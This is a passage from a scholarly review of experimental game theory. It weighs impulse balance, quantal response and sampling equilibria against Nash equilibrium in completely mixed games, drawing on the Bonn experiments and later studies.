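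Chmura and colleagues later repeated the check with simulated players who learn over 200 rounds. Impulse matching, the learning rule built on impulse balance, did better in the transformed games. So did reinforcement learning, whose distance from the data was nearly 1.3 times as large in the original games. Action-sampling learners did worse in the transformed games. Impulse matching still fitted significantly better than reinforcement learning when both were applied to the transformed games. This is better evidence than the 2008 argument that loss aversion is only part of the explanation, but it does not show that impulse matching could succeed without loss aversion.

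### Free parameters

The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether it is good for a theory to have no free parameters. Brunner and colleagues granted that this can appeal to theorists, but thought that fixing the loss weight at 2 "makes the model less suitable for empirical applications". Applied researchers usually want to let loss aversion vary between people, and impulse balance in its standard form does not allow this.

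Selten and Chmura hold "exactly the opposite point of view". A theory without parameters gives a prediction before anyone collects data, so it is easy to see how accurate the prediction was. If a theory has a parameter, researchers must first fit it to the data, and what they then call a prediction is partly a description of those data. Selten and Chmura ask what we learn about behaviour from such a fit if the fitted value varies widely from one simple game to the next.

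Brunner and colleagues estimated each parameter four times, and the estimates varied widely. They estimated it once on the Bonn games, twice on the matching pennies game (with and without loss aversion), and once on four asymmetric matching pennies games that Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber published in 2000.

| Concept | Parameter | Value for the Bonn games | Range over the four estimates |
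|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | λ | 1.05 | 0 to 3.62 |
| Action sampling | observations of opponents | 12 | 1 to 12 |
| Payoff sampling | trials of each action | 6 | 1 to 6 |

At the low ends of the first two ranges, the concepts predict an even split whatever the payoffs. This is true when λ is 0, and also for action sampling with a single observation. In that case player 1 plays U exactly when she sees an L, so p = q, and player 2 plays L exactly when she sees a D, so q = 1 − p, and both must be one half. Each concept therefore fitted at least one set of data best when its prediction did not depend on the payoffs.

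The range of λ is somewhat less damaging than the ranges of the sample sizes. Part of the spread in λ may reflect how much a point was worth in different laboratories, but sample sizes have no units. If people drew twelve observations in Bonn and one elsewhere, a theory of sampling should explain why, and neither sampling concept does. The variation in fitted parameters counts against Selten's own action sampling as much as against quantal response, although the reply uses it mainly to defend impulse balance.

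Selten and Chmura also question whether the older experiments can support parameter estimates. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data came from eight independent groups, compared with 108 in Bonn, and their four games were very similar. The older studies generally lacked the Bonn design's systematic variation of games, long series of rounds and number of independent observations. Selten and Chmura add that they are not criticizing the original studies, which had other aims. The objection is reasonable, since a few similar games provide little information about a parameter. But if the data are too weak to estimate λ, they also give only weak support to Selten and Chmura's claim that their ranking holds there, with both sampling concepts ahead of quantal response and impulse balance doing at least as well as quantal response.

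#### Is impulse balance really free of parameters?

Two earlier studies of auctions, one by Axel Ockenfels and Selten and the other by Tibor Neugebauer and Selten, had estimated parameters for impulse balance. Selten and Chmura reply that those parameters measured how much it bothers a bidder to lose the auction, rather than the weight on losses. In those auctions the security level is always zero, so no bidder can fall below it and the double weight on losses never applies. They say the weight was always 2 in the studies where losses of money did matter.

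In their 2008 article on the Bonn experiment, Selten and Chmura write that they decided to test the version with double losses in the main experiment because it had already fitted the pilot games better than the version without. Data therefore played a part in the choice. However, the results for the twelve games in the main experiment do not include the pilot data, so they are a fair test of a rule fixed in advance. A weight of 2 does better in those games than 1 or 3, which counts in its favour because nobody had tuned it to them.

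The other three alternatives each had one parameter fitted to the same data used to evaluate them. This gave them only a small advantage, since each parameter had to fit 24 observed frequencies. If λ were fixed at 1.05, or the sample size at twelve, and not re-estimated, the model would have no free parameters in the next experiment, just like impulse balance. Such a test, with payoffs converted to a common unit for λ, would be fairer than either side's reanalysis of old data.

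In their reply, Selten and Chmura suggest the more ambitious remedy of predicting the parameter from the structure of the game or from the players' abilities, such as memory. For action sampling, the unused memory scores from the Bonn sessions would have been an easy place to start.

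## Tests in other games and against newer models

In 2011 both sides took most of their evidence from the Bonn games and had fitted most of the parameters to the same games. New games are a harder test because researchers can use a sample size or loss weight from the Bonn games without changing it. Selten and his co-authors ran two further experiments, one on a market that firms enter in turn and one on games in which each player has three actions.

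### Firms that enter a market in turn

Goerg and Selten (2007), in *Experimental Investigation of a Cyclic Duopoly Game*, studied a market that one new firm can enter each period. A firm that enters stays for two periods. In game A, a firm earns 10 in a period when it has the market to itself and 2 in a period when it shares the market. A firm that stays out earns 5 in total, so entering an empty market is always better than staying out. Entering an occupied market pays 4 if the next firm also enters and 12 if it doesn't. They later added game B, in which entering an occupied market pays 6 or 13 and staying out pays 9.

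Let e be the probability that a firm enters an occupied market. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, entering and staying out have the same expected payoff. In game A this means that 4e + 12(1 − e) = 5, so e = 7/8.

Staying out always pays 5, so a payoff sampler's choice depends only on her trials of entry. With six trials in game A, she stays out only if the next firm entered every time. If it entered in five of the six, she would earn 32 points from entering, against 30 from staying out. The entry probability e therefore satisfies e = 1 − e⁶, which gives 0.778.

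Impulse balance is harder to apply, because a firm that stays out never learns what the next firm would have done if it had entered. Goerg and Selten assume that the player imagines a next firm that behaves as she does. With probability e² she enters and meets another entrant, which gives an impulse of 5 − 4 = 1 to stay out. With probability (1 − e)² she stays out and imagines that the next firm would have stayed out too, which gives an impulse of 12 − 5 = 7 to enter. Setting e² equal to 7(1 − e)² gives an entry probability of 0.726, and counting losses double lowers it to 0.652.

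In Bonn, 132 students took part in 22 independent groups of six, and 11 groups played each game. The experiment lasted 200 rounds. Three members of each group decided in odd rounds and three in even rounds, so each person made 100 decisions. Nearly everyone entered empty markets. The table shows how often they entered occupied markets, with the predictions calculated from the definitions.

| Entry into an occupied market | Game A | Game B |
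|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Nash equilibrium (mixed) | 0.875 | 0.571 |
| Impulse balance, losses counted double | 0.652 | 0.449 |
| Impulse balance, losses counted once | 0.726 | 0.536 |
| Payoff sampling, n = 6 | 0.778 | 0.553 |

Goerg and Selten reported that payoff sampling did best across the two games, with a mean squared distance of 0.0056, against 0.0092 for impulse balance and 0.0248 for Nash equilibrium. Its lead over impulse balance was significant at the 5% level.

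That lead comes from a mistake in their payoff-sampling equation. The probability that exactly k of n trials of entry met another entrant is C(n, k)eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, but their equation omits the factor (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With six trials, the omission doesn't affect game A, where only the case k = 6 matters and the factor equals 1. In game B, a sampler stays out if four, five or six of her trials met another entrant. Without the factor, the equation gives 0.424, almost exactly the observed frequency. The correct solution is 0.553, which is nearly as far from the observed frequency as Nash equilibrium is.

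With this correction, payoff sampling with n = 6 scores about 0.014 over the two games, worse than impulse balance but better than Nash equilibrium. With n = 5 it scores about 0.008, about the same as impulse balance. Goerg and Selten warned in 2007 that fitting a sample size gives payoff sampling an unfair advantage when there is only one probability to predict.

The success of impulse balance depends on how losses are counted. When Goerg and Selten had data only for game A, they counted losses once. They argued that entering is the only way to learn what other firms do, and that this extra reason to enter cancels one of the two reasons for regretting a loss. The resulting prediction, 0.726, was very close to the data. Once they had data for both games, they counted losses double. Game A requires a loss weight slightly below 1 and game B one of about 2.5, so no single weight fits both. This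 weakens the claim that impulse balance has no free parameter.

The two games are also not completely mixed. Each has two further equilibria. In one, the firms of odd periods always enter an occupied market and those of even periods never do, and in the other the roles are reversed. Behaviour moved some way towards these equilibria and had not settled down. In game B the average squared gap between the entry rates of odd and even players rose from 0.15 in their first 50 decisions to 0.37 in their last 50, when the typical gap was about 0.6. An average entry rate of 0.42 therefore combines people who entered often with people who seldom did. The experiment is good evidence against the mixed Nash equilibrium, but does little to show which procedural concept is better.

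### The bailiff and the poacher

*Generalized Impulse Balance* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2013) extended impulse balance to games with more than two actions and tested it on 26 versions of a game Selten invented. A poacher chooses one of three ponds to steal fish from, and a bailiff chooses one to guard. The bailiff earns 1 if both choose the same pond and 0 otherwise. The poacher earns the value of the chosen pond if the bailiff guards a different one, and 0 if caught.

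With three actions, it isn't obvious which way an impulse points, since two actions may both have been better than the one chosen. Chmura and colleagues solve this by defining the impulse towards an action, for each action of the opponent, as its payoff minus the lowest payoff the player could have received. They average these impulses, weighted by how often the opponent plays each action, and the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its average impulse. With two actions, the rule reduces to the balance equations for the Bonn games without the double weight on losses.

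In this game the lowest payoff is always 0, so the impulses equal the payoffs. The bailiff's impulse towards a pond is the probability that the poacher goes there, so she guards each pond exactly as often as the poacher visits it. If the ponds are worth V₁, V₂ and V₃ and the bailiff guards pond i with probability pᵢ, the poacher visits it with a probability proportional to (1 − pᵢ)Vᵢ. Together these conditions give

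pᵢ = Vᵢ / (Z + Vᵢ),

where Z is the number that makes the three probabilities add up to 1.

In one version the ponds are worth 91, 21 and 19.5. Nash equilibrium predicts that the poacher visits each pond a third of the time, because only then is the bailiff indifferent between them. It also predicts that the bailiff guards the largest pond 79% of the time. Impulse balance predicts that both players choose the largest pond 56% of the time.

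The dispute over loss aversion doesn't arise in these games, because loss aversion can't explain any advantage of impulse balance over Nash equilibrium. A player who always chooses the same pond can guarantee only 0, so no payoff falls below the security level and the double weight on losses never applies.

The experiment took place in 2007 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with 1,246 students. As in Bonn, groups with four players in each role played 200 rounds with random matching, but each student played two games. Twelve groups played each game. The equilibrium is completely mixed in 12 of the 26 games. In the other 14, the smallest pond is worth so little that neither player goes there in equilibrium.

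| Mean squared distance, summed over six frequencies | Nash equilibrium | Generalised impulse balance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 completely mixed games | 0.205 | 0.115 |
| 14 games with an unused pond | 0.346 | 0.135 |
| All 26 games | 0.281 | 0.126 |

Impulse balance came closer to the data than Nash equilibrium in every game, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in 23 of them. In 14 games, Nash equilibrium predicts no visits to the smallest pond, so any theory that allows for occasional visits has an advantage. The completely mixed games are a better test, and in those impulse balance clearly predicted the bailiffs better, but its advantage for the poachers was not significant. This is surprising, because poachers are the players whose own payoffs differ between ponds, and impulse balance, unlike Nash equilibrium, allows for that.

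The fit also varies widely between similar games. Impulse balance has a distance of only 0.002 with ponds worth 9, 6 and 3, about as small as random choice allows, but 0.183 with ponds worth 9, 6 and 2. Such a small change in payoffs should make little difference to the accuracy of any theory that responds smoothly to them. Chmura and colleagues do not discuss the difference, and something other than the payoffs, perhaps differences between sessions, may have affected play.

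The main limitation of the Shanghai study is that it compared impulse balance only with Nash equilibrium. Quantal response and both sampling concepts also beat Nash equilibrium in Bonn, so the Shanghai results do not show that impulse balance is better than those three concepts.

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) applied the idea behind impulse balance to Selten's horse, a three-player game that is not completely mixed. They found very little support for the refinement of Nash equilibrium that Selten had used the game to illustrate. In most groups, the path of play over 50 periods was close to that of simulated players who adjusted towards whatever would have paid more.

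### Fixed pairs and professional athletes

Selten and Chmura thought that the danger of being predictable would push fixed pairs towards Nash equilibrium. In the Bonn groups this danger was small, because player 1s could not tell one player 2 from another and so could not learn any one player's habits.

In Game 1, player 2 would earn 8 points a round if her opponent foresaw every choice, about 0.9 less than the equilibrium mixture guarantees. If she instead plays in an unpredictable order and chooses L 69% of the time, the average frequency in Bonn, she falls short of that guarantee by at most 0.22 points a round, even against an opponent who knows the frequency. Players in fixed pairs therefore have a good reason to avoid patterns but only a weak one to play the equilibrium frequencies.

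In the laboratory, fixed pairs came close to the equilibrium frequencies in O'Neill's card game but not in the games of Erev and colleagues. Equilibrium predicts the play of professional athletes better. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders published a study of serves in matches between leading tennis players, many of them at Wimbledon. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate the direction. The payoffs are the server's chances of winning the point for each combination of choices. Nobody knows these chances, so Walker and Wooders could not calculate the equilibrium frequencies. Instead they tested whether servers won equally often in both directions, as they should in equilibrium if they use both. The difference in winning rates was no larger than chance would produce. The same kind of test rejected equilibrium in O'Neill's data. But the tennis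 players switched direction more often than if they had chosen at random.

Shih-Hsun Hsu, Chen-Ying Huang and Cheng-Tao Tang replied in 2007 with a broader set of matches, including women's and junior matches. They again found equal winning rates and found no excess switching.

Equal winning rates are a success for the theory. In game 1 in Bonn, by contrast, player 1s earned 2.4 points less from U than from D. But the test of winning rates is not very sensitive. If a player wins 60% of points and makes 80 serves, half in each direction, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 11 percentage points between the two winning rates. Quantal response predicts that the more frequent direction wins slightly more often, which a test on so few serves could easily miss. The payoffs are also unknown, so one cannot calculate the procedural concepts' predictions and compare them with equilibrium.

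Professionals also have years of practice and play for high stakes, so fixed opponents may not explain their success. To separate skill from setting, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professional footballers and students play O'Neill's card game in the laboratory. They reported in 2008 that the footballers played close to minimax and the students did not. Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that many footballers who overplayed a card in the first half of the experiment underplayed it in the second, so their overall frequencies were closer to minimax than their play in either half. By several measures the students played closer to minimax than the footballers. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley, also in 2010, found no sign that professional poker, bridge and football players carried equilibrium play into the laboratory.

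### Looser versions of quantal response

Since 2011 theorists have mostly developed quantal response further rather than the two sampling concepts or impulse balance. The logit formula is one somewhat arbitrary way to describe people who choose better actions more often. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) study what still follows from general conditions without the formula. They test the results on the Bonn data of 2008 and on the four matching pennies games of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber.

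The loosest version, regular quantal response, requires little more than that players choose better actions more often and choose an action more often when its payoff rises. Many response rules satisfy these conditions, so the theory predicts a region of frequencies instead of a point. In the Bonn games this region covers on average 18% of all possible pairs (p, q).

Friedman and Mauersberger's symmetric version also assumes that both players use the same response rule, that only payoff differences matter, and that the names of the actions do not. They prove that, with two actions per player, these assumptions add one condition, which is that the player with the larger difference in expected payoff between her two actions must also make the more lopsided choices. Game 1 meets this condition, since the difference was 2.4 points for player 1s, who chose their more frequent action 92% of the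 time, and 0.13 points for player 2s, who chose theirs 69% of the time. The condition reduces the region to less than 7% of all pairs.

For each game, Friedman and Mauersberger found each version's closest prediction to the data and tested whether that prediction could have produced the observed frequencies. The distances in the table are straight-line distances, not squared.

| | Logit | Symmetric | Regular |
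|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, Bonn games | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Bonn games in which the test rejects it at the 5% level | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Average distance, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Of these, games in which the test rejects it at the 5% level | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The logit version was rejected in more than half of the Bonn games, even with a separate λ for each one. The other two versions were bound to fit more closely, because each version includes the narrower ones as special cases. Overall, though, the symmetric version does well in Bonn for a theory that predicts such a small region.

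The data from two Bonn games, 7 and 8, reject even regular quantal response. In game 7, player 1s chose U 14% of the time, so R earned player 2 an average of 9.97 points and L earned 9.42. Yet player 2s chose L 56% of the time, which contradicts any theory in which people choose the better action more often. This fits the earlier guess that some subjects were trying to cooperate, since a player 2 who wanted to keep player 1 on U would have to answer with L.

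Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis's *M Equilibrium* (2018) drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs. Players choose better actions more often, but their beliefs need only rank the actions by expected payoff in the same order as the opponents' actual behaviour does. Friedman and Mauersberger point out that M equilibria, taken together, allow the same choices as regular quantal response. M equilibrium therefore has the same average distance of 0.012 in the Bonn experiment and fails in the same two games. The experiment did not ask subjects what they expected, so it did not test the model's predictions about beliefs. According to *S Equilibrium*, the sets of choices that M equilibrium allows can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

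In all four McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber games, player 2s were less noisy than player 1s, a difference that symmetric quantal response does not capture. Player 2's payoffs were symmetric, so she only had to judge whether player 1 was choosing U more or less than half the time. Friedman and Mauersberger suspect that people make fewer mistakes when the best reply is easier to find, even if no more money is at stake.

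In one of the Bonn games, four versions of quantal response with different formulas, including logit, all predict almost exactly the observed frequencies if one can choose the parameter freely. Friedman and Mauersberger warn that an experiment with such games could hardly distinguish between these versions. They also suggest that symmetry could sharpen other theories, such as Duarte Gonçalves's model of sequential sampling and models in which players' beliefs are random.

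### First-time play

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent experiment on two-by-two games, which tested how people play a game they have never played before. The experiment collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people online, using 1,208 computer-generated games. Counting each game once for each role gives 2,416 decision problems. Each person played 20 different games once each, against a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end.

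Zhu and colleagues scored theories by "completeness", where 0% means predicting no better than random guessing and 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained on the choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model of a risk-averse player who assumes her opponent chooses at random, and who responds to that belief with some noise, scored 82%.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment does not test Nash equilibrium in completely mixed games, because they removed every game that lacked an equilibrium in pure strategies. It also measured first choices, whereas stationary concepts predict long-run frequencies. Someone who plays a game once, without feedback, has no past choices to sample and has felt no impulses. Nash equilibrium and quantal response do give predictions, but only by assuming correct beliefs that a first-time player has no way of acquiring.

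In game 1, first choices and long-run play can differ widely. A player 2 who assumes that player 1 chooses at random expects 8.5 points from L and 13 from R, so she plays R. After some rounds she will notice that player 1 hardly ever plays U, and that R therefore seldom earns 18 points. Over 200 rounds, the player 2s in Bonn chose L 69% of the time. A model that predicts first choices well could therefore predict long-run play badly, and vice versa.

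When Zhu and colleagues assumed two steps of reasoning and let both the player's noise and the noise she expects from her opponent vary from game to game, completeness rose to 96%. People were noisier and took longer in games with features that make the best reply harder to find. In a second experiment with 500 new games, they were also less sure of their choices in such games. This agrees with what Friedman and Mauersberger suspect about the McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber games, where subjects had many rounds to learn, so the link between difficulty and noise may still matter for repeated play.

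## What a good fit shows about how people choose

The tests so far compared how often people chose an action with how often a theory predicted they would. The procedural concepts also describe what goes on in one person's head. She tries each action six times, or recalls a dozen of her opponents' choices, or regrets a payoff she has just missed. It is tempting to infer the procedure from the frequencies, by an argument like this:

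1. In completely mixed games, average play lies close to the frequencies that a procedural solution predicts.
2. If average play lies close to a procedure's prediction, that is evidence that people use the procedure.
3. So people in these games choose by that procedure.

Selten and Chmura did not draw this conclusion in 2008, but they came closer in 2011, when they suggested that impulse balance fits well partly because the players it models do not optimise.

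The first step is sound for the Bonn games, where all four alternatives come much closer to the observed play than Nash equilibrium does. The second step holds only in a weak form, because a match favours one procedure over another only if the match would be less likely under the other.

### Rival procedures that agree

In game 4, the corrected predictions of the four alternative concepts all lie within 0.05 of each other, while a typical group of subjects was 0.06 away from the average group. Game 4 therefore provides almost no evidence about which of the four is right, however well they fit. The predictions differ more in other games, but over all twelve the four concepts fit about equally well.

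The four alternatives to Nash equilibrium probably make such similar predictions partly because people respond gradually in all of them. In game 1, a player 1 who maximises never plays U if player 2s choose L less than 10/11 of the time, and always plays U if they choose L more often. Under the alternatives, she plays U somewhat more often as L becomes more common. When L is at its Nash frequency, she would choose U between 34% of the time (impulse balance) and 70% of the time (action sampling with twelve observations), far more than the Nash frequency of 1/11. That makes R attractive to player 2s, so L becomes less common until few player 1s still want to play U. Any rule with a gradual response pushes play in this direction. Three of the four concepts also have a parameter fitted to the Bonn data, which brings their predictions closer together.

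The good fit is therefore evidence for what the four concepts share, which is that people respond to their own payoffs but do not switch all at once from one action to the other when the better reply changes. This behavior counts against Nash equilibrium, but it could result from a small remembered sample, a feeling of regret or a tendency to make mistakes.

### The individuals behind the averages

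In game 1, player 1s chose U 7.9% of the time. Each of them may have played it in about 16 of the 200 rounds, or about 8 in every 100 may have played it in every round while the rest never did. The average would be the same in both cases, but in the second nobody would be sampling or balancing anything.

Chmura and colleagues reused the Bonn data to test whether learning models could reproduce both the group averages and each person's choices. They focused on four models. Two were action-sampling learning and impulse matching, which turn action sampling and impulse balance into learning rules. The other two were reinforcement learning and self-tuning experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a model by Teck Ho, Colin Camerer and Juin-Kuan Chong that keeps a score for each action. After each round, self-tuning EWA adds the player's full payoff to the score of the chosen action. It adds half of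 what the other action would have earned to that action's score, but only if those earnings would have at least matched what the player received. Old scores fade faster when opponents' last two choices differ from their longer record. The player usually chooses the action with the higher score.

For the group test, Chmura and colleagues simulated 500 groups for each game. Each group had eight artificial players who all followed the same model for 200 rounds. Impulse matching came closest to the observed averages, with action-sampling learning just behind. Self-tuning EWA did about as badly as reinforcement learning, with a squared distance from the data 18 times that of impulse matching. Its players chose each action roughly half the time in every game.

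For the individual test, they gave each model a real subject's history up to a given round and had it predict her next choice. If x is the probability that the model assigned to the action she then chose, it scored

1 − 2(1 − x)²

for that round. A certain and correct prediction scores 1, a certain and wrong one scores −1, and a coin flip always scores 0.5. Averaged over 864 subjects, self-tuning EWA now came first, with 0.637. Impulse matching was second, and action-sampling learning was last of the four, though still better than a coin flip.

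A more demanding comparison is with a forecaster who knows only how often people in that game chose each action on average. Calculated from the published frequencies, this forecaster's score is about 0.60. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse matching did significantly better, and action-sampling learning did significantly worse. So action sampling can predict how often a population will choose U but is not much help in predicting when a particular person will. Even the best model, with a person's whole history available, improves the score only from about 0.60 to 0.64, leaving most of the round-to-round variation in people's choices unexplained.

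Chmura and colleagues point out that the two models that beat the average frequencies both include a reaction to payoffs the player missed. This is some evidence at the individual level for the idea behind impulse balance. It is limited, but better than the evidence from the equilibrium's fit. Self-tuning EWA best described 47% of subjects, impulse matching 23%, a rule that repeats the last choice 13%, and reinforcement learning and action sampling about 8% each. Chmura and colleagues warn that these shares depend on which models are compared, but the spread makes it hard to believe that everyone used the same procedure.

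The model that was best for individuals was nearly the worst for groups. Chmura and colleagues suggest that the artificial players in a simulation adjust to an inaccurate history and so create another one for each other. When the model works from a real person's record, its history is corrected every round. A model can therefore do well on either the individual or the group test without describing how people choose.

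Chmura and colleagues moved two further models to an appendix because they performed badly, although both are closely related to successful equilibrium concepts. In payoff-sampling learning, a player draws one sample from her past payoffs with U and another from her past payoffs with D, then picks the action with the higher total. This model predicted individuals' choices worse than a coin flip. It fit best with a sample size of two for groups and one for individuals, whereas payoff-sampling equilibrium fits best with six. One likely reason is that the equilibrium assumes fresh trials against current opponents, while a player who seldom chooses U has only a few old payoffs from it to sample.

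The other was impulse-balance learning, in which a player feels an impulse only after choosing the worse action, as in the original theory. It has the same resting point as impulse matching, but it also predicted individuals worse than a coin flip. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2008), in *Learning in experimental 2 x 2 games*, an earlier draft of the study, found that its simulated players were still far from that resting point after 200 rounds. In game 1 they chose (0.164, 0.417), while the equilibrium is (0.068, 0.580). So even if impulse balance equilibrium predicts the averages well, the most literal version of the theory does not produce them in as many rounds as the subjects played.

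The draft also reported that repeating the last choice predicted individuals better than any learning model, but the published article reversed this. The published result is more believable. Subjects repeated their previous choice in 74% of rounds, so a rule that always predicts repetition with certainty scores about 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, slightly worse than a coin flip. The draft sensibly points out that a theory may be right about why people switch actions and still fail to predict when they do, because the timing depends on things like how closely someone is paying attention. It compares this to a trail of ants, whose direction is much easier to describe than the movements of one ant.

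### Playing against a program

In a game between people, each player's behaviour depends on the other's, which makes it difficult to work out either player's rule. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, dealt with this by replacing one of the players with a program. They fitted reinforcement learning and an older version of EWA to the choices of human pairs. New subjects played another person for 23 rounds, and then each unknowingly played against one of the fitted models.

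The fitted models matched average human play, which is the usual test, but they adjusted to their opponents in a way that people did not. In the zero-sum game Pursue-Evade, both human players chose Left in 44.1% of rounds, and two simulated EWA players did so in 44.2%. When a program played against a human, it usually moved further towards its best reply the more often the human chose Left, and it did so very regularly. In the game Gamble-Safe, the human's frequency of Left accounted for 96% of the variation in the reinforcement learner's frequency when the program was the column player. Human pairs showed no significant relationship of this kind in either game.

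The programs' adjustments were also too weak to raise their earnings. In six comparisons, the programs never earned significantly more against people than humans in the same role did, and in two they earned significantly less.

People are much bolder when there is something obvious to exploit. Shachat and Swarthout review earlier experiments in which subjects faced an opponent with a fixed mixture. In a 1962 experiment, the experimenter played minimax for 100 rounds and then switched to an even split, and the subjects' share of best replies rose from about 20% to about 70%. In Shachat and Swarthout's own 2004 experiment, people began to exploit a program once its mixture was more than 15% away from minimax. Many ended up playing only the best reply, whereas someone who follows impulse balance would keep mixing.

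Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter asked subjects in a similar game what they expected their opponents to do. According to Shachat and Swarthout, the answers swung wildly from round to round, and people often said they were certain of the opponent's next action. These answers don't look like beliefs based on twelve random observations. If an opponent plays each action half the time, all twelve observations will be the same in only about one sample in 2,000. People may be relying on the last two or three rounds, or on a pattern they think they see. Either procedure would differ from the one that fits the Bonn averages.

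These experiments used fixed opponents, and the programs did not include action sampling or impulse balance. The experiments still show that a model can match averages while misdescribing how people adjust.

### If points do not measure what players want

Selten and Chmura calculated the Nash predictions from points, each worth 1.6 cents. But Nash equilibrium depends on what players want, and they may care about risk or the other person's payoff as well as their own points. If so, the experiment may have rejected only the combination of Nash equilibrium with selfish, risk-neutral players, not Nash equilibrium itself, and there would be less need for a procedural explanation.

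Risk aversion doesn't make Nash equilibrium fit these data better. Suppose the value of a payoff is its square root, so each extra point is worth less than the last. In game 1, player 1 then gains √10 − √9 ≈ 0.16 by choosing U against L, and √10 − 0 ≈ 3.16 by choosing D against R. Player 1 is now willing to mix only if player 2 plays L more often, and player 2 only if player 1 plays U slightly more often. The equilibrium frequency of U rises from 0.091 to 0.108, and that of L from 0.909 to 0.951. The subjects played U with frequency 0.079 and L with frequency 0.690, so both predictions get worse. With this utility, the predicted frequency of L rises in eleven of the twelve games, although it was already too high in all twelve.

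For 0.69 to be the equilibrium frequency of L, player 1 would have to be implausibly risk-loving, valuing the step from 9 to 10 points about four fifths as much as the first nine points together. The largest swing in her payoff in game 1 is also only 16 cents, and a person with ordinary caution about money should be almost indifferent to risks of that size.

Concern for fairness is more plausible, because subjects in the pilot games reported trying to cooperate. But a simple dislike of unequal payoffs also moves the predicted play in the wrong direction in game 1. If each point of difference between the two payoffs lowers both players' utility by a quarter of a point, the equilibrium becomes (0.200, 0.966). Player 1 has even more reason to avoid UR, where she gets 0 and the opponent gets 18.

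Tavoni (2009), in *Incorporating Fairness Motives into the Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Quantal Response Equilibrium*, adjusted both concepts for fairness, using a reference point based on how payoffs are divided between the players, and applied them to experimental two-by-two games. From best fit to worst, the order was quantal response with fairness, ordinary impulse balance, impulse balance with fairness, ordinary quantal response and Nash equilibrium. The adjustment thus improved quantal response but worsened impulse balance. As with loss aversion, it probably helps only a theory whose errors happen to lie in the direction it corrects. If it simply described what players want, one might expect it to improve both concepts. The ranking also predates the published correction of the Bonn calculations, so the low rank of ordinary quantal response is somewhat uncertain.

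The objection cannot be dismissed completely, because some utilities will always make the equilibrium fit the data. The Nash frequency of L depends only on the ratio between player 1's two payoff differences, so anyone free to choose player 1's utilities for each game can reproduce any frequency. The objection is therefore worthless unless the utilities come from independent evidence. Experimenters could measure them first, for instance by having the same subjects choose between lotteries and divide money with a stranger, and then calculate the equilibrium. Until someone finds such utilities that fit the twelve games, it is reasonable to count the Nash predictions as wrong.

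### Errors that cost very little

Another defence of Nash equilibrium is that the subjects had almost no incentive to do better. The table shows the payoff losses in game 1 at the observed frequencies, (0.079, 0.690). Player 1's average payoff from U, for example, is 0.690 × 10 + 0.310 × 0 = 6.90.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better action, average points | D, 9.31 | L, 8.92 |
| Worse action, average points | U, 6.90 | R, 8.79 |
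| How often players chose the worse action | 7.9% | 31% |
| Average loss per round | 0.079 × 2.41 = 0.19 | 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.04 |
| Loss over 200 rounds | 38 points, or 0.61 euros | 8 points, or 0.13 euros |

These losses are about 2% and 0.5% of what the players earned from the game, so even a capable person might not bother to avoid them. On this view, the gap between 0.69 and 0.909 arises because players have little reason to be careful, and no special procedure is needed to explain it.

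The usual reply is that the deviations from Nash equilibrium are systematic. Errors scattered evenly around the equilibrium would go in both directions, but player 2s chose L less often than predicted in all twelve games. Careless clicking could still explain this pattern, because it would pull every frequency towards one half, and the Nash frequency of L is above one half in every game.

Carelessness pushes choices toward an even split, so it should have made player 1s play U too often, since their Nash frequency of U is below one half in every game. In eight of the twelve games, however, they played U less often than the equilibrium predicts. That makes sense if they had noticed that player 2s were choosing R more than expected, which makes U less profitable. People evidently responded to incentives of a few cents a round.

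Errors cost players more in game 7, where the same calculation gives a loss of about 1.71 euros for player 1s and 0.99 euros for player 2s. These are still small sums, but people who cared only about money and learned from experience had more reason to change their behaviour there, and Nash equilibrium fits game 7 worst of all the games.

Errors that reduce payoffs only slightly are still a serious problem for inferring from a good fit that people follow a procedure. Quantal response predicts that people make systematic errors where those errors have little effect on their payoffs, and it fits the Bonn data about as well as the sampling concepts do. The systematic deviations are therefore evidence against Nash equilibrium, but they do not favour the view that people sample over the view that they are not trying very hard.

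### What would identify a procedure

An equilibrium shows only one point on each player's response curve, where the two curves cross. An experimenter can trace the rest of a player's curve by using a program as the opponent. The table shows how often player 1 is predicted to choose U in game 1 against opponents that play L with a fixed frequency, using the parameters that fitted the Bonn data.

| Frequency of L | Maximiser | Payoff sampling, n = 6 | Action sampling, n = 12 | Quantal response, λ = 1.05 | Impulse balance |
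|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.69 | 0% | 11% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 26% | 27% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 74% | 88% | 62% | 50% |

The four alternatives differ by at most four percentage points at 0.69, the frequency observed in Bonn, but by up to 38 at 0.95. The opponents should be a changing population of programs, as in Bonn, because a person who faces one fixed opponent may start looking for patterns. Researchers would also need to look at each person's choices, since an average of 74% could come from a mixture of maximisers and people who hardly respond.

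Changing the stakes would distinguish quantal response from the other concepts. If every point in game 1 were worth 8.4 times as much, the quantal response prediction would move from (0.042, 0.638) to (0.070, 0.882), close to Nash equilibrium, while the two sampling concepts and impulse balance would predict no change. The experiment would be expensive, at about 240 euros per subject, though a shorter one might be enough. It would also directly test the complaint that errors cost subjects little money.

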